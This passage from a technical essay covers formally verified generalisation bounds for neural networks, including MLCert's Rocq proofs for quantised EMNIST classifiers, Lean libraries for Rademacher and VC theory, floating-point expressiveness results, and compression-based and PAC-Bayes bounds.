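3. Keep this run only if the accuracy of p on the training examples exceeds its expected accuracy on D by more than ε.

MLCert defines the meaning of this program as the total probability of the runs that survive step 3, which is the probability that the training accuracy overstates the true accuracy by more than ε. The theorem shows that this probability is at most |Params| · exp(−2ε²m), where |Params| is the number of possible settings of the weights. For the perceptron, |Params| is 2^(32(n+1)). MLCert works with accuracy rather than error, so its guarantees take the form "at least 77% accurate".

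Step 3 can't be run because D is unknown, so it is used only in the Rocq proofs. The version that Rocq converts into executable code leaves out step 3 and just draws the examples and trains the network.

In the formal definition, step 1 is a sum over all possible training sets, each weighted by its probability. Tassarotti, Vajjha and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Formal Proof of PAC Learnability for Decision Stumps* that this restricts MLCert to discrete distributions. This matters for theorems about real-valued measurements, but hardly at all for stored data, since an image file can take only finitely many values.

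The theorem also requires that the examples be independent and that the expected accuracy lie strictly between 0 and 1. The second requirement is a technicality, because a model that is always right or always wrong on D has a training accuracy equal to its expected accuracy, whatever the sample.

### A trainer about which the proof assumes nothing

Few people would want to train a neural network inside a proof assistant, so for networks trained in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, MLCert replaces step 2 with a variable called oracle. This variable stands for any function from training sets to weights, and using it doesn't change the bound.

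This works because the union bound covers every possible setting of the weights, so the oracle can be training code full of bugs or even a program designed to find the most misleading weights. The starting weights can also be random, because fixing the random seed makes the trainer an ordinary function of the data.

Bagnall and Stewart compare this approach with proofs that a learning procedure is stable, meaning that it returns nearly the same model when its training set changes slightly. A bound based on stability does not depend on the number of weights and could be tighter. But the proof would have to cover the training code, including TensorFlow's optimisations, which they call "a daunting task".

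Because the theorem assumes nothing about training, it applies equally to good and bad training and does not guarantee an accurate network. A network with arbitrary weights also satisfies it, probably with an accuracy near 10% on both the training digits and new ones. Bagnall and Stewart note that a training procedure can have a tight generalisation bound even if it fails to reach a low training error quickly.

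### How little the proof needs to know about floats

The proof uses the fact that `predict` returns some label for each combination of weights and input, and that there are finitely many combinations of weights. Each prediction is then right or wrong, and Hoeffding's inequality applies. The theorem holds however `predict` computes the label. It would hold even if every addition in the network returned the same number, though the measured accuracy would presumably be very low.

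Axioms for floats are therefore enough. The project's code repository, OUPL's *MLCert* (2018), has one file containing the axioms for 32-bit floats and another that builds bit vectors on axiomatised arrays. The axioms declare the types and their operations, and give the number of floats and vectors. A bit-level model of binary32 would turn these counts into theorems and shrink the trusted base, but it would not change ε.

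### Importing a network from TensorFlow

MLCert stores a network's weights in a record that it calls a kernel, which is unrelated to the kernel of a proof checker. For a network with one hidden layer, the record contains the weights of both layers, plus a shift and a scale for each layer. Rocq expands the record into the full network of inputs, weighted sums and units that replace negative numbers with zero. In the union bound, |H| is the number of possible records.

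The shift and scale are for quantised networks. A 2-bit weight has only four possible codes, so a layer can use only four different weight values. The program converts each code to a more precise format, then applies the layer's shift and scale, which training can adjust to change the four values. The weights in a layer share one shift and one scale, so these add only 64 bits in total. If each weight had its own 16-bit shift and 16-bit scale, it would take up 34 bits, more than an ordinary binary32 number.

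During training, TensorFlow simulated the 2-bit weights but kept 32-bit versions for its small adjustments. The bound depends only on the number of bits in the final codes, shifts and scales, since the finished model uses nothing else. A Python script then writes a Rocq file containing the record, along with a theorem and proof for a network of that size. Rocq's extraction mechanism then translates the network into an OCaml or Haskell program.

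The count must include everything that the training data determine, even if it is stored outside the weights. Suppose the program that prepares 784-pixel images subtracts from each pixel its average over the training set. Storing those averages in binary32 takes 25,088 bits, more than the whole 2-bit network below, and a bound that left them out would be wrong.

### The EMNIST bounds, recomputed

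Bagnall and Stewart tested MLCert on EMNIST Digits, a collection of handwritten digits with 240,000 images for training and 40,000 for testing. Their networks have 784 inputs, ten hidden units and ten outputs, which makes 7,940 weights. The sizes in bits are

2-bit weights: 784·10·2 + 10·10·2 + 4·16 = 15,944

16-bit weights: 784·10·16 + 10·10·16 + 4·16 = 127,104.

They set δ at one in a billion, so ln(1/δ) is 20.7. For the 2-bit network,

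ε = √( (15,944 · 0.6931 + 20.7) / 480,000 ) = √0.02307 ≈ 0.152.

The same calculation for the 16-bit network gives 0.4285, which the paper rounds up to 0.429. For a test set of 40,000 images, B is zero and ε is √(20.7/80,000), or 0.016, whatever the size of the network.

| | 2-bit weights | 16-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training images | 92.5% | 95.8% |
| Accuracy on test images | 92.6% | 95.7% |
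| ε from training images | 0.152 | 0.429 |
| True accuracy at least, from training images | 77% | 53% |
| ε from test images | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| True accuracy at least, from test images | 91% | 94% |

Guessing would get about 10% of digits right, so even a guarantee of 53% is informative. But the bounds are very loose. They allow training and test accuracy to differ by 15 and 43 percentage points, while the actual difference is a tenth of a point for both networks. The less accurate network also gets the better guarantee.

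Accepting a higher failure probability would barely tighten this bound. For the 2-bit network, the bits account for 11,052 of the 11,072 in the numerator, so raising δ from one in a billion to 0.05 leaves ε at 0.152. The same change would cut the test-set margin from 1.6 percentage points to 0.6.

Obvious duplicates among the models don't explain the bound's looseness either. The ten hidden units can be put in 10! orders, about 3.6 million, without changing what the network computes in real-number arithmetic. Merging these duplicates would save only about 22 of the 15,944 bits.

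Langford weakens a KL bound to get Hoeffding's inequality. Using the KL bound directly, with the same bit counts, would raise the two guarantees from 77% and 53% to about 82% and 59%. Bagnall and Stewart suggest leaving zero weights out of the description, which would reduce B.

Two illustrative calculations, not taken from the paper, show how the bound scales with the number of bits per weight. With 32-bit weights, the EMNIST network would have about 254,000 bits and ε would be about 0.61. If its training accuracy were also 95.8%, the bound would guarantee 35% accuracy. With 64-bit weights, the guarantee would drop to about 10%, the same as guessing. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) calls a bound vacuous if it does no better than guessing random labels. By that standard, the discretization trick gives a vacuous bound at 64-bit weights, even for this small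 network.

The second illustration is a language model with seven billion 16-bit weights, or 112 billion bits. Getting ε down to 0.1, for a loss between 0 and 1, would take about 3.9 trillion independent examples. Developers train models on trillions of tokens (word fragments), but neighbouring tokens in a document are far from independent.

### What the 77% depends on

The Rocq theorem for the 2-bit network includes the bit count but not the trained weights or the measured accuracy of 92.5%. Bagnall and Stewart measured the accuracy by running the extracted program on the images. The claim that the network is at least 77% accurate therefore depends on both a proved inequality and a measurement made outside the proof assistant, and the trusted base has to cover both.

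The mathematical side depends on Rocq's checker, the axioms about floats and vectors, and two inequalities from information theory that MLCert assumes without proof. By Gibbs' inequality, the relative entropy KL is never negative. Pinsker's inequality gives a lower bound on KL in terms of how far apart the two distributions are. For two coins, this is the step from KL(q‖p) to 2(p−q)² in the derivation of Hoeffding's inequality. Both are textbook results, so the main risk is misstating them in Rocq. Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing concentration inequalities in ROCQ*, have since formalized the theory of inequalities like Hoeffding's, originally to certify election audits. A new version of MLCert could probably rely on fewer axioms.

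Some of the software has to be trusted without proof. *Œuf* (Mullen, Pernsteiner and colleagues, 2018) describes Rocq's extraction as a large, complicated process that users have to trust, and offers a verified compiler for part of the language as an alternative. The float operations are axioms, which have no code to extract, so someone has to supply an implementation of each one. There are also three unverified scripts. One converts TensorFlow's weights into a Rocq file, another feeds images to the extracted network and counts the correct answers, and a third averages the counts.

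Most errors in extracting the weights would leave the bound valid, as long as each prediction still depends only on the weights and the image. If the conversion script swapped two rows of weights, for example, the extracted network would differ from the one TensorFlow trained and would probably be worse. But Bagnall and Stewart would have measured the accuracy of the swapped network, which is also one of the 2^15,944 in the class, so the bound would hold for it. An error in the script that counts correct answers is more dangerous because it would make the measured accuracy, and therefore the bound, wrong, so those few lines of Python probably deserve more scrutiny than the float axioms.

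### Changing the arithmetic after the measurement

In the EMNIST experiment, Bagnall and Stewart measured the extracted program, so the guarantee applies to that program and its arithmetic. TensorFlow normally works in binary32. Rocq's *Library Coq.extraction.ExtrOCamlFloats* translates Rocq's built-in floats into OCaml's native floats, which are binary64, so the TensorFlow and extracted versions may label an input differently when its top two scores are nearly equal.

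Suppose a company measures training accuracy in TensorFlow and then installs the extracted program. The theorem holds for any predict function, so it is true of both versions. But it bounds the extracted program's true accuracy in terms of that program's own training accuracy, which nobody has measured. Using the TensorFlow accuracy in that bound is a mistake, even though the proof and the bit count are correct.

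The obvious remedy is to measure again with the program that will be used. If that is impractical, there is a simple inequality. Whenever the extracted program makes a mistake, either the TensorFlow version makes a mistake on the same input or the two versions disagree. Hence

true error of extracted program ≤ true error of TensorFlow version + probability that they disagree.

Checking for disagreement requires no labels, so a company could do it on many new images. Without a limit on disagreement, the bound for the TensorFlow version implies nothing about the extracted program.

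### Why prove a bound when a test set is tighter?

For the 16-bit network, the bound from 40,000 test images guarantees 94% accuracy, while the bound from 240,000 training images guarantees 53%. Langford recommends that researchers report classification results with the test-set bound, and thinks training-set bounds can help in designing learning algorithms. Bagnall and Stewart acknowledge the gap but give several reasons for proving generalisation anyway.

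A test-set bound uses up examples that could have gone into training, and *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (2025) notes that this can make the model worse when data is scarce. A bound from training error avoids this by using every example for both training and certification, though Bagnall and Stewart limit this argument to "very small model classes". But counting bits works worst on small samples. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a margin of ten percentage points allows a model of at most 24 bits, or twelve 2-bit weights. Setting aside 150 of those examples as a test set gives the same margin for a model of any size.

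More refined training-set bounds have not clearly overturned this. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) compared test-set bounds with PAC-Bayes bounds, which generalise the union bound by giving models different weights, on small synthetic classification problems. The PAC-Bayes bounds could be competitive with a simple test-set bound but were looser than the one computed from the exact binomial tail.

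A test set can also help bound the error of a classifier that is later trained on all the data. *Some Theory For Practical Classifier Validation* (2015) describes a method that trains one classifier on part of the data and validates it on the rest, then trains a second classifier on all the data. The second classifier's error is at most the first's error plus the rate at which the two disagree, by the same inequality as for two versions of a program. If the first has an error of at most 5% and they disagree on at most 2% of inputs, the second has an error of at most 7%.

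Bagnall and Stewart's argument about independence is more convincing. A test-set bound assumes that the test images had no influence on the weights, and researchers often break this rule without noticing, for instance by trying many variants and reporting the one that scored best. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) warns that a true test set is rare, because other people have usually evaluated their own classifiers on it already. A proof assistant cannot check whether this has happened. The union bound avoids the problem because it covers all possible weights. It does require the architecture and number format to be fixed in advance, but a breach of that rule is easy to correct for, since choosing among 1,000 architectures after seeing the data adds only about ten bits.

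A training-set bound also has the advantage that ε is known before training starts. Any 2-bit network of this shape, trained on 240,000 independent images, will have a gap of at most 15.2 points, except with a probability of one in a billion. A test set can only be used after training, to check whether a particular model generalised. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* argues that a meaningful bound should also predict how learning algorithms behave under a wide range of conditions, so that it can guide the design of new ones. MLCert's bound does badly by that standard, because a designer who followed it would choose 2-bit weights, which gave the less accurate of the two networks.

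The other reasons concern the proof assistant more than training error. Bagnall and Stewart want proofs that other researchers can download and recheck. The formula here is short enough to check by hand, so the gain is modest, but tying the bit count to the actual data type makes it harder to forget to count items such as the shifts and scales.

They also want a specification for classifiers that form part of a larger verified system. It is not obvious what makes an image classifier correct, and *Certified Multiplicative Weights Update* (Stewart, 2017) had already suggested proof of generalisation to a well-specified distribution as one possible answer. In their example, a brake controller relies on a neural network, and a bound on the network's expected error could serve as a lemma in a proof that the controller will, with high probability, brake hard enough to stop the car. MLCert proves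 both kinds of bound, and either has the right form for such a lemma, so an engineer with enough independent test data would use the test-set version.

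## Learning theory in proof assistants and the real-number models it assumes

MLCert's training-set bound depends on the number of possible weight settings. If the weights are real numbers, that number is infinite and the bound is useless, even though a few dozen examples are enough to learn a real-valued threshold to within 10%. Learning theory can also measure a class of functions by how its members can behave on a sample, regardless of how many members there are. Most machine-checked learning theory since MLCert takes this approach. Its theorems cover far more classes, but these classes usually contain functions on real numbers, and a program that rounds may compute a different function.

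### Two ways to measure an infinite class

A class of yes-or-no classifiers shatters a set of points if its members can produce every possible labelling of them. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set the class shatters. Threshold classifiers, which output 1 below the threshold and 0 above it, can give a single point either label, but with two points they cannot label the left one 0 and the right one 1. Their VC dimension is therefore 1.

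Thresholds can produce only 11 of the 1,024 possible labellings of ten points. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class of VC dimension d produces at most about m^d labellings of m points, out of 2^m possible. A union bound over labellings then replaces the union bound over models. A class needs at least 2^d different models to shatter d points, so a class whose models are each stored in B bits has VC dimension at most B.

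Rademacher complexity also works for real-valued losses, and it depends on the sample actually drawn. Toss a coin for each of n examples to get signs σ₁ to σₙ, each +1 or −1, and find the function in the class whose values correlate best with them. The complexity is the average over all 2ⁿ sign patterns:

R̂ = average over σ of sup_f | (1/n) Σₖ σₖ f(xₖ) |.

Here sup is the largest value over the class, or the least upper bound if there is no largest.

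For example, on three points, a single fixed function with values ±1 has complexity 1/2. Threshold functions with the same values match six of the eight sign patterns, either exactly or with every sign reversed, and score 1 on each. They score 1/3 on the two alternating patterns, so their complexity is the average, 5/6. A class that can produce every labelling has complexity 1. As the number of points grows, the first two complexities fall towards zero and the third stays at 1.

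### The Lean proof of a Rademacher bound

Sonoda and colleagues prove in Lean that low Rademacher complexity implies good generalisation. Their central quantity is the uniform deviation U, the largest gap between sample average and true average across all functions in the class. If the functions are the losses of different models, U bounds how far the true error of the model selected by training can exceed its measured error.

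The first step, symmetrisation, bounds the expected value of U. Imagine a second, independent sample x′₁ to x′ₙ, and replace each function's true average by its average on that sample. This cannot lower the expected largest gap. Since xₖ and x′ₖ come from the same distribution, exchanging them changes no expected value, but it reverses the sign of f(xₖ) − f(x′ₖ). One can therefore attach a random sign to each difference. Splitting the result into one sum for each sample gives

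E[U] ≤ 2R,

where R is the expected value of R̂ over samples.

A small expected value does not rule out an occasional bad sample. If every function lies between −b and b, replacing one example changes U by at most 2b/n. McDiarmid's inequality extends Hoeffding's inequality from averages to any function of independent variables that no single variable can change by much. Applied to U, it gives

Pr[ U ≥ 2R + ε ] ≤ exp(−nε²/2b²),

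so with probability at least 1−δ,

U ≤ 2R + b√( 2 ln(1/δ) / n ).

For losses of 0 or 1, b is 1 and the last term is about 13 percentage points for 360 images at δ = 0.05, twice the margin from Hoeffding's inequality. The factor of two comes from allowing negative losses. Subtracting 1/2 from every loss reduces b to 1/2 and removes the factor of two, while leaving U unchanged.

The first application is to linear functions w·x, where w has length at most W and x has length at most X. For given signs, the supremum is at most W/n times the length of Σₖ σₖxₖ. Averaged over all signs, the cross terms in the squared length cancel and leave at most nX². Hence

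R̂ ≤ WX/√n,

whatever the number of weights. An image of 8 by 8 pixels with values between 0 and 1 has length at most 8, so with W = 1 and 10,000 images the complexity is at most 0.08.

Sonoda and colleagues also cover weights whose absolute values sum to at most W. If each input has d coordinates, none larger than X∞ in absolute value, the bound is (X∞W/√n)·√(2 ln 2d). For the same images and W = 1, the bound is about 0.03, and a million times as many pixels would only double it.

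Both results concern the scores w·x rather than classification errors. Extending them to a loss that changes gradually with the scores requires the contraction inequality, which Sonoda and colleagues leave for future work. *FormalSLT* (Sneiderman, 2026), another Lean library, includes this inequality, along with VC bounds and PAC-Bayes bounds for both finite and more general collections of models.

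For classes without such a simple formula, Sonoda and colleagues prove a version of Dudley's entropy integral. Let N(u) be the smallest number of functions in the class such that every other member is within u of one of them, where distance is the root-mean-square difference on the sample. If no member has a root-mean-square value above c, then for any ε between 0 and c/2,

R̂ ≤ 4ε + (12/√n) ∫ √(ln N(u)) du, with u running from ε to c/2.

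This holds for the version of R̂ without the absolute value. The proof approximates each function coarsely, then at scales that halve each time. The corrections at each scale form a finite set, to which a bound for finite classes applies, and the integral adds up their contributions. In bit counting, the last bit of a weight counts the same as the first, whereas in Dudley's integral fine distinctions contribute less to the bound because the corrections they make are small.

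### Measurability, and when it matters

A bound on the probability that U is large assumes that this event is measurable, since measure theory assigns probabilities only to measurable sets. U is large when some member of the class has a large gap, so the event is a union of one set per member. Countable unions of measurable sets are always measurable, but this union is uncountable when the weights are real numbers, so it may not be. Textbooks often skip this problem, but a proof assistant does not accept the proof until someone addresses it.

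Sonoda and colleagues first prove their theorem for countable classes, then extend it to parameter spaces with a countable dense subset, such as the reals, where the rationals are dense. The supremum over that subset equals the supremum over the whole class if f and its true average both change continuously with the parameters. They derive the continuity of the average from the bound b and a mild topological condition. They could not find these conditions stated together in the standard texts.

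Because of its continuity requirement, the extended theorem does not directly cover the error rate of a classifier with real weights. The classifier's error on a given input jumps from 0 to 1 when a small change of weights moves the input across the decision boundary. With floating-point weights the class is finite, so the countable version applies.

The problem arises even for a learner with one parameter. Tassarotti and colleagues proved in Lean that decision stumps (threshold classifiers) are learnable. *Verification of ML Systems via Reparameterization* (2020) describes the learner as setting its threshold at the largest training example labelled 1. This is never above the true threshold, so the stump errs only on inputs between the two. Its true error exceeds ε only if all n training examples miss a region of probability at least ε just below the true threshold, which happens with probability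 at most (1−ε)ⁿ. 29 examples are therefore enough to keep the error at or below 10% with probability at least 95%.

On paper, the proof is nearly complete at this point, but in Lean, Tassarotti and colleagues also had to show that the learner is a measurable function of its training data. Otherwise, its error would have no well-defined distribution. Sonoda and colleagues note that textbooks often assume this kind of measurability without proof. The stump proof separates the argument about the learner's behaviour from the measure theory, so most of it resembles the proof on paper.

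Other recent work weakens the measurability assumption in the VC proof. That proof also draws a second sample, and its bad event is that some classifier's error on that sample exceeds its training error by at least ε/2. Krapp and Wirth had required the largest gap between these two errors, over all classifiers, to be a Borel function, a standard form of measurability. *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning* (Gupta, 2026) shows that the bad event need only differ from a measurable set by a set of probability zero. The bad event meets this condition whenever the classifiers depend on their parameters and inputs in a Borel-measurable way and the true labelling is measurable.

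Gupta's example shows that the weaker condition covers more classes. Let A be a set of real numbers that is analytic (a continuous image of a Borel set) but not Borel. The class contains the classifier that always outputs 0 and, for each a in A, a classifier that outputs 1 only at a. Its VC dimension is 1. Suppose the correct label is always 0, the training sample is a single point x, and the second sample is a single point y. Some classifier in the class is right on x and wrong on y exactly when y is in A and differs from x. The set of such pairs (x, y) is not Borel, but it still has a probability in Gupta's sense.

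*Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the maps in its proof are measurable. Where the bad event may not be measurable, the Lean proof bounds its outer measure, which is defined for every set.

These measurability problems do not arise when inputs and weights are finite bit vectors. An 8 by 8 image in binary32 is one of 2^2,048 patterns, so there are finitely many possible samples of a given size, and every set of them is measurable. The supremum over the weights is an ordinary maximum. If the inputs are real but the weights take finitely many values, it is enough to check that each model's loss is measurable. Gupta's example also causes no problem, because every finite set is Borel. Measurability therefore affects whether a real-number theorem is correct as stated, but it does not change the size of the bound for stored models.

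### AI-written proofs and the checks on them

Sonoda and colleagues spent more than two years on the Rademacher library and wrote most of it by hand. From mid-2025 they used AI for routine work such as converting between number types, but it could not reliably produce complete proofs.

Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, gave AI a much larger role. They produced about 30,000 lines of Lean in some 500 hours of supervised work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.5. People planned the proofs and the agent filled in the details. Requests without pointers to relevant lemmas failed about 70% of the time. A written specification with the exact statement, the lemmas to use, a detailed plan and firm limits cut first-attempt failures to about 15%.

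The library proves Dudley's theorem for a broad family of random processes, as well as strong results on functions of Gaussian variables. Zhang and colleagues report that textbook versions of Dudley's theorem often omit integrability conditions or hide the constant. They also had to supply a step that textbooks skip, extending an inequality from smooth functions to a larger class. The agent kept failing at this step because a standard lemma requires non-negative functions and t ln t is negative between 0 and 1. It succeeded with the fourth specification, in which they instructed it to shift the function upwards first.

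Zhang and colleagues' most worrying cases were three false statements that survived several rounds of AI review. One treated a rectangle as an upper bound on the area under a non-monotone curve. The agent left the proofs unfinished and proposed ever larger rewrites until people constructed counterexamples. The researchers recommend that people review every target statement before anyone tries to prove it.

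FormalSLT's development relied on automatic checks. *From Agents to Axioms*, a 2026 workshop paper, describes a run of almost 62 hours in which AI agents submitted 67 sets of changes and the project accepted 60. To be accepted, a change had to compile in Lean and pass an audit for unfinished proofs and extra axioms. These checks would have kept out unfinished proofs of the three false statements, but not a true theorem that differs from the intended one.

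An AI-driven proof search under human guidance produced Gupta's *Formal Learning Theory Kernel*, which contains 354 theorems in 21,522 lines. Gupta verified it with comparator, a tool for judging Lean proofs. The paper describes comparator as the strictest standard for AI-assisted work.

### Linear networks that compute non-linear functions

A uniform bound covers only the functions in its class. Suppose the class consists of the linear functions w·x, and a program evaluates one of them with rounding. The function it computes is usually not exactly linear, so the bound does not by itself relate the program's training error to its true error.

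Suppose the first layer of a two-layer network adds 2²⁴ to its input, the second subtracts 2²⁴, and there is no non-linear function between them. In exact arithmetic, the network is linear and its output equals its input. In binary32, inputs of 0, 1, 2 and 3 give 0, 0, 2 and 4. For inputs between 0 and 2, the output is 0 if the input is at most 1, and 2 otherwise, so the network acts as a threshold classifier on that range.

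Rounding usually matters much less. If every computed score is within η of the exact one, the Rademacher complexity of the programs exceeds that of the linear functions by at most η. For the 8 by 8 images with W = 1, the earlier bound on rounding error gives an η of about 0.00003, while the complexity can be up to 0.08. But using this correction requires a proof that η is small, and someone can choose weights that make η large.

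OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) deliberately used floating-point error to make linear layers compute nonlinear functions. TensorFlow replaced most results smaller in magnitude than min = 2⁻¹²⁶ with zero instead of storing them as subnormal numbers. With a = 2.5 min, b = −1.6 min and c = min, (a + b) + c then gives min and (b + c) + a gives 2.5 min, while the exact sum is 1.9 min. The experiment used three linear layers and scaled the values passed between them down to this range.

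Ordinary training could not exploit the effect, because the software computed gradients as if the layers were linear. OpenAI instead used evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and move towards those that help. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the network got 96.7% of test images right, compared with 92% for the same architecture after ordinary training. The two networks differed in training method as well as scale, so the comparison does not isolate the contribution of rounding. Still, in exact arithmetic the three layers would be equivalent to a single linear layer, and OpenAI attributes the improvement to the non-linearity that rounding introduces.

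No bound for linear functions covers that program. A bound based on counting bits does, but the network has 669,706 weights and biases. With 32 bits for each and MNIST's 60,000 training images, ε is about 11, which is far too large to be useful.

*Expressive Power of ReLU and Step Networks under Floating-Point Operations* (2024) studied networks with two simple activation functions, the functions applied between layers. In *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025), Hwang, Lee and colleagues proved that for any target function on inputs between −1 and 1, some floating-point network gives exactly the target's rounded value at every representable input. This holds for most common activation functions and even for the identity, which leaves its input unchanged. It follows that a program containing only floating-point additions and multiplications, without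 branches or loops, can reproduce any terminating floating-point program on finite inputs.

Hwang and colleagues assumed that sums run from left to right. In *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026) prove that four layers are enough for any fixed order of addition, again including the identity. The weights may depend on the order, so a network built for one machine may compute a different function on another. The result also covers several activation functions implemented with small errors. It fails for a correctly rounded cosine because, over a moderately wide range of inputs, no cosine network can represent a function that takes different values at 0 and at the smallest positive float. *Floating-Point Networks with Automatic Differentiation Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions* (2026) extends the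 theory to the gradients that software computes.

The class of all floating-point "linear" networks can therefore produce any labels on any finite set of distinct inputs within range. Its Rademacher complexity for ±1 labels is 1, so a uniform generalisation bound for it is vacuous. Real linear classifiers with an offset, by contrast, have a VC dimension of 65 on 64 input variables. Limiting network size restores a finite bound, since the VC dimension cannot exceed the number of bits in the weights. The theorems prove that weights producing arbitrary labels exist, but they do not show that ordinary training finds them. A proved limit on rounding error for the weights and inputs in use would rule out such weights.

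### Numerical bounds for trained networks

None of the developments after MLCert gives a numerical error bound for a trained deep network. Sonoda and colleagues evaluate their general theorem only for linear functions, and the stump proof covers a single threshold. Gupta's results establish when a probability exists but do not determine how large it is.

Zhang and colleagues apply their library to linear regression and to regression with a limit on the sum of the weights' absolute values. For linear regression, they show that the average squared error is at most C₁σ²r/n, where σ² is the variance of the noise and r is the number of independent input directions. In Lean, they prove only that some positive constant C₁ exists, so the bound cannot be calculated numerically. The bound applies to error at the training inputs, and extending it to new inputs requires another theorem.

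Li and colleagues do give explicit constants for part of their result. It concerns learners whose output one can reconstruct from k of the n training examples. If such a learner does at least as well on the training data as a fixed classifier with true error L, its own true error is at most

L + 12√(LΓ) + 20Γ,

where Γ is roughly (k ln n + ln(1/δ))/n. Their full learner combines this with earlier results that the Lean proof takes as hypotheses, and it need not be efficient to run. They did not apply it to a trained network.

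FormalSLT comes closest, with a checked bound of 0.073268 on the Brier risk of a predictor over 8,224 occupancy observations. The Brier risk is the expected squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome. Always predicting 50% would give 0.25, so the bound is informative. But it applies to a choice between two predictors and their average risk along the stream already observed, and does not limit the risk on future data.

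MLCert's guarantees of 77% and 53% are therefore the only numerical bounds in this group computed from a neural network's training error, and the networks they cover have one hidden layer. To get a numerical bound for a deep network from the Lean version of Dudley's integral, someone would have to prove a bound on N(u) for the architecture, evaluate it for the trained model, and relate the real-number network to the program that runs.

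## Error bounds computed for quantised and compressed networks

Bagnall and Stewart's error bounds for networks that classify handwritten digits depend on how many settings a network's bits could have taken. A network whose weights are mostly zero therefore gets the same margin as one whose weights look random, although a much shorter file could describe the first. If the margin depends on the length of that file instead, useful bounds become possible even for networks with billions of parameters. But these bounds almost always apply to a compressed version of the network, and a modest test set often gives a tighter bound.

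### Giving simple models a larger share of δ

Before seeing the data, choose a code that assigns each possible model h a string of |h| bits. The code must be prefix-free, meaning that no model's string is the beginning of another's. Kraft's inequality then limits how many models can have short strings:

Σₕ 2^(−|h|) ≤ 1.

A sequence of fair coin tosses, written as zeros and ones, begins with the string for h with probability 2^(−|h|). It cannot begin with the strings of two different models, because the shorter string would then be the beginning of the longer one. These events are therefore mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add up to at most 1.

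The ordinary union bound divides the failure probability δ equally among the models. Here, model h gets the share δ · 2^(−|h|), so models with short strings get more. Putting that share into Hoeffding's inequality gives

p(h) ≤ p̂(h) + √( (|h| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m ).

The chance that the bound fails for at least one model is at most the sum of the shares, which is at most δ by Kraft's inequality. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds for every model at once, including the one that training selects. The formula is the earlier one with |h| in place of B, and the two agree if every model's string has B bits.

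This argument works even for infinitely many models, but the code must be fixed before anyone sees the data. As in MLCert, choices made after seeing the data add to the bit count, so picking the best of eight compression settings adds three bits. A decompression program fixed beforehand adds none.

### 300 bits and 5,000 examples

Suppose a network has 10,000 bits of weights and gets 10% of its 5,000 training examples wrong. With δ = 0.05, counting all 2^10,000 settings gives a margin of 83 percentage points, so the bound on the true error is 93%, which is too high to be useful.

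Now suppose that a compression program, chosen in advance, shrinks the weights to a file of 300 bits. Files of different lengths do not form a prefix-free code by themselves, so the length has to come first. The Elias delta code, a standard way of writing whole numbers, takes 15 bits to write 300. The total is 315 bits, and the margin is

√( (315 · 0.6931 + 3.0) / 10,000 ) = √0.0221 ≈ 0.149.

The true error is therefore at most 24.9%, or about 21% with the tighter KL bound.

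By Kraft's inequality, at most one in 2^9,685 of the possible weight settings can have a string this short. A network with random weights would essentially never get such a bound, so a good bound is possible only if training finds a network that the code can describe briefly. Holding out 500 of the 5,000 examples as a test set would give a margin of 5.5 points regardless of the length of the network's string.

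### The PAC-Bayes form

PAC-Bayes bounds replace the single model with a probability distribution over models. The prior P is a distribution fixed before the data, and the posterior Q is any distribution chosen afterwards. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, use a bound equivalent to the following one, which holds for every Q at once with probability at least 1−δ:

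KL( R̂(Q) ‖ R(Q) ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln( (2 + √(2m)) / δ ) ) / m.

R(Q) and R̂(Q) are the true and measured errors, averaged over models drawn from Q. On the left, KL measures how far apart two coins are. On the right, KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over models h drawn from Q. It is large when Q favours models that P gave little weight.

If Q puts all its weight on one model h, KL(Q‖P) is ln(1/P(h)). A prior that gives h a weight of at least 2^(−|h|) makes this at most |h| ln 2, which is the description-length penalty again. In theory, |h| could be the length of the shortest program that outputs the model. That length can't be computed in general, but the size of any actual file encoding the model is an upper limit on it, which is enough for the bound.

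Spreading Q over many models can lower the penalty. If P is uniform over 2^B models and Q is uniform over 2^k of them, the penalty is (B − k) ln 2. Low-order bits that barely affect the predictions can then vary freely without adding to the penalty. However, the bound covers a randomised predictor that draws new weights for each input, which few people deploy.

Dziugaite and Roy obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for deep networks in 2017 by adjusting Q to minimise a PAC-Bayes bound on a two-class version of MNIST. In 2019, Zhou and colleagues' *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* combined a bound based on compressed size with off-the-shelf compression to give the first non-vacuous guarantees for realistic architectures on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues chose how far to compress each network by weighing its size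 against its training error. Shuffling the pixels, which destroys the images' structure, made the bounds worse.

### Language models and dependent tokens

Language models present a further difficulty because neighbouring tokens are not independent examples. In 2024, Lotfi and colleagues first avoided this dependence by treating each document as one example. But Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues note in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (2025) that modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. Non-vacuous document-level bounds therefore required compressing the model more than a hundredfold, which badly damaged its performance.

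In a second paper that year, Lotfi and colleagues used a martingale inequality to treat individual tokens as examples. The inequality applies to the difference, for each token, between the model's loss and its expected loss given the preceding text. Each difference has an expected value of zero whatever text came before, so their sum stays small even though the tokens depend on one another. The resulting bound is weaker because it does not cover new documents. It limits only the expected loss if each next token were redrawn while the preceding text stayed as it was in the training data.

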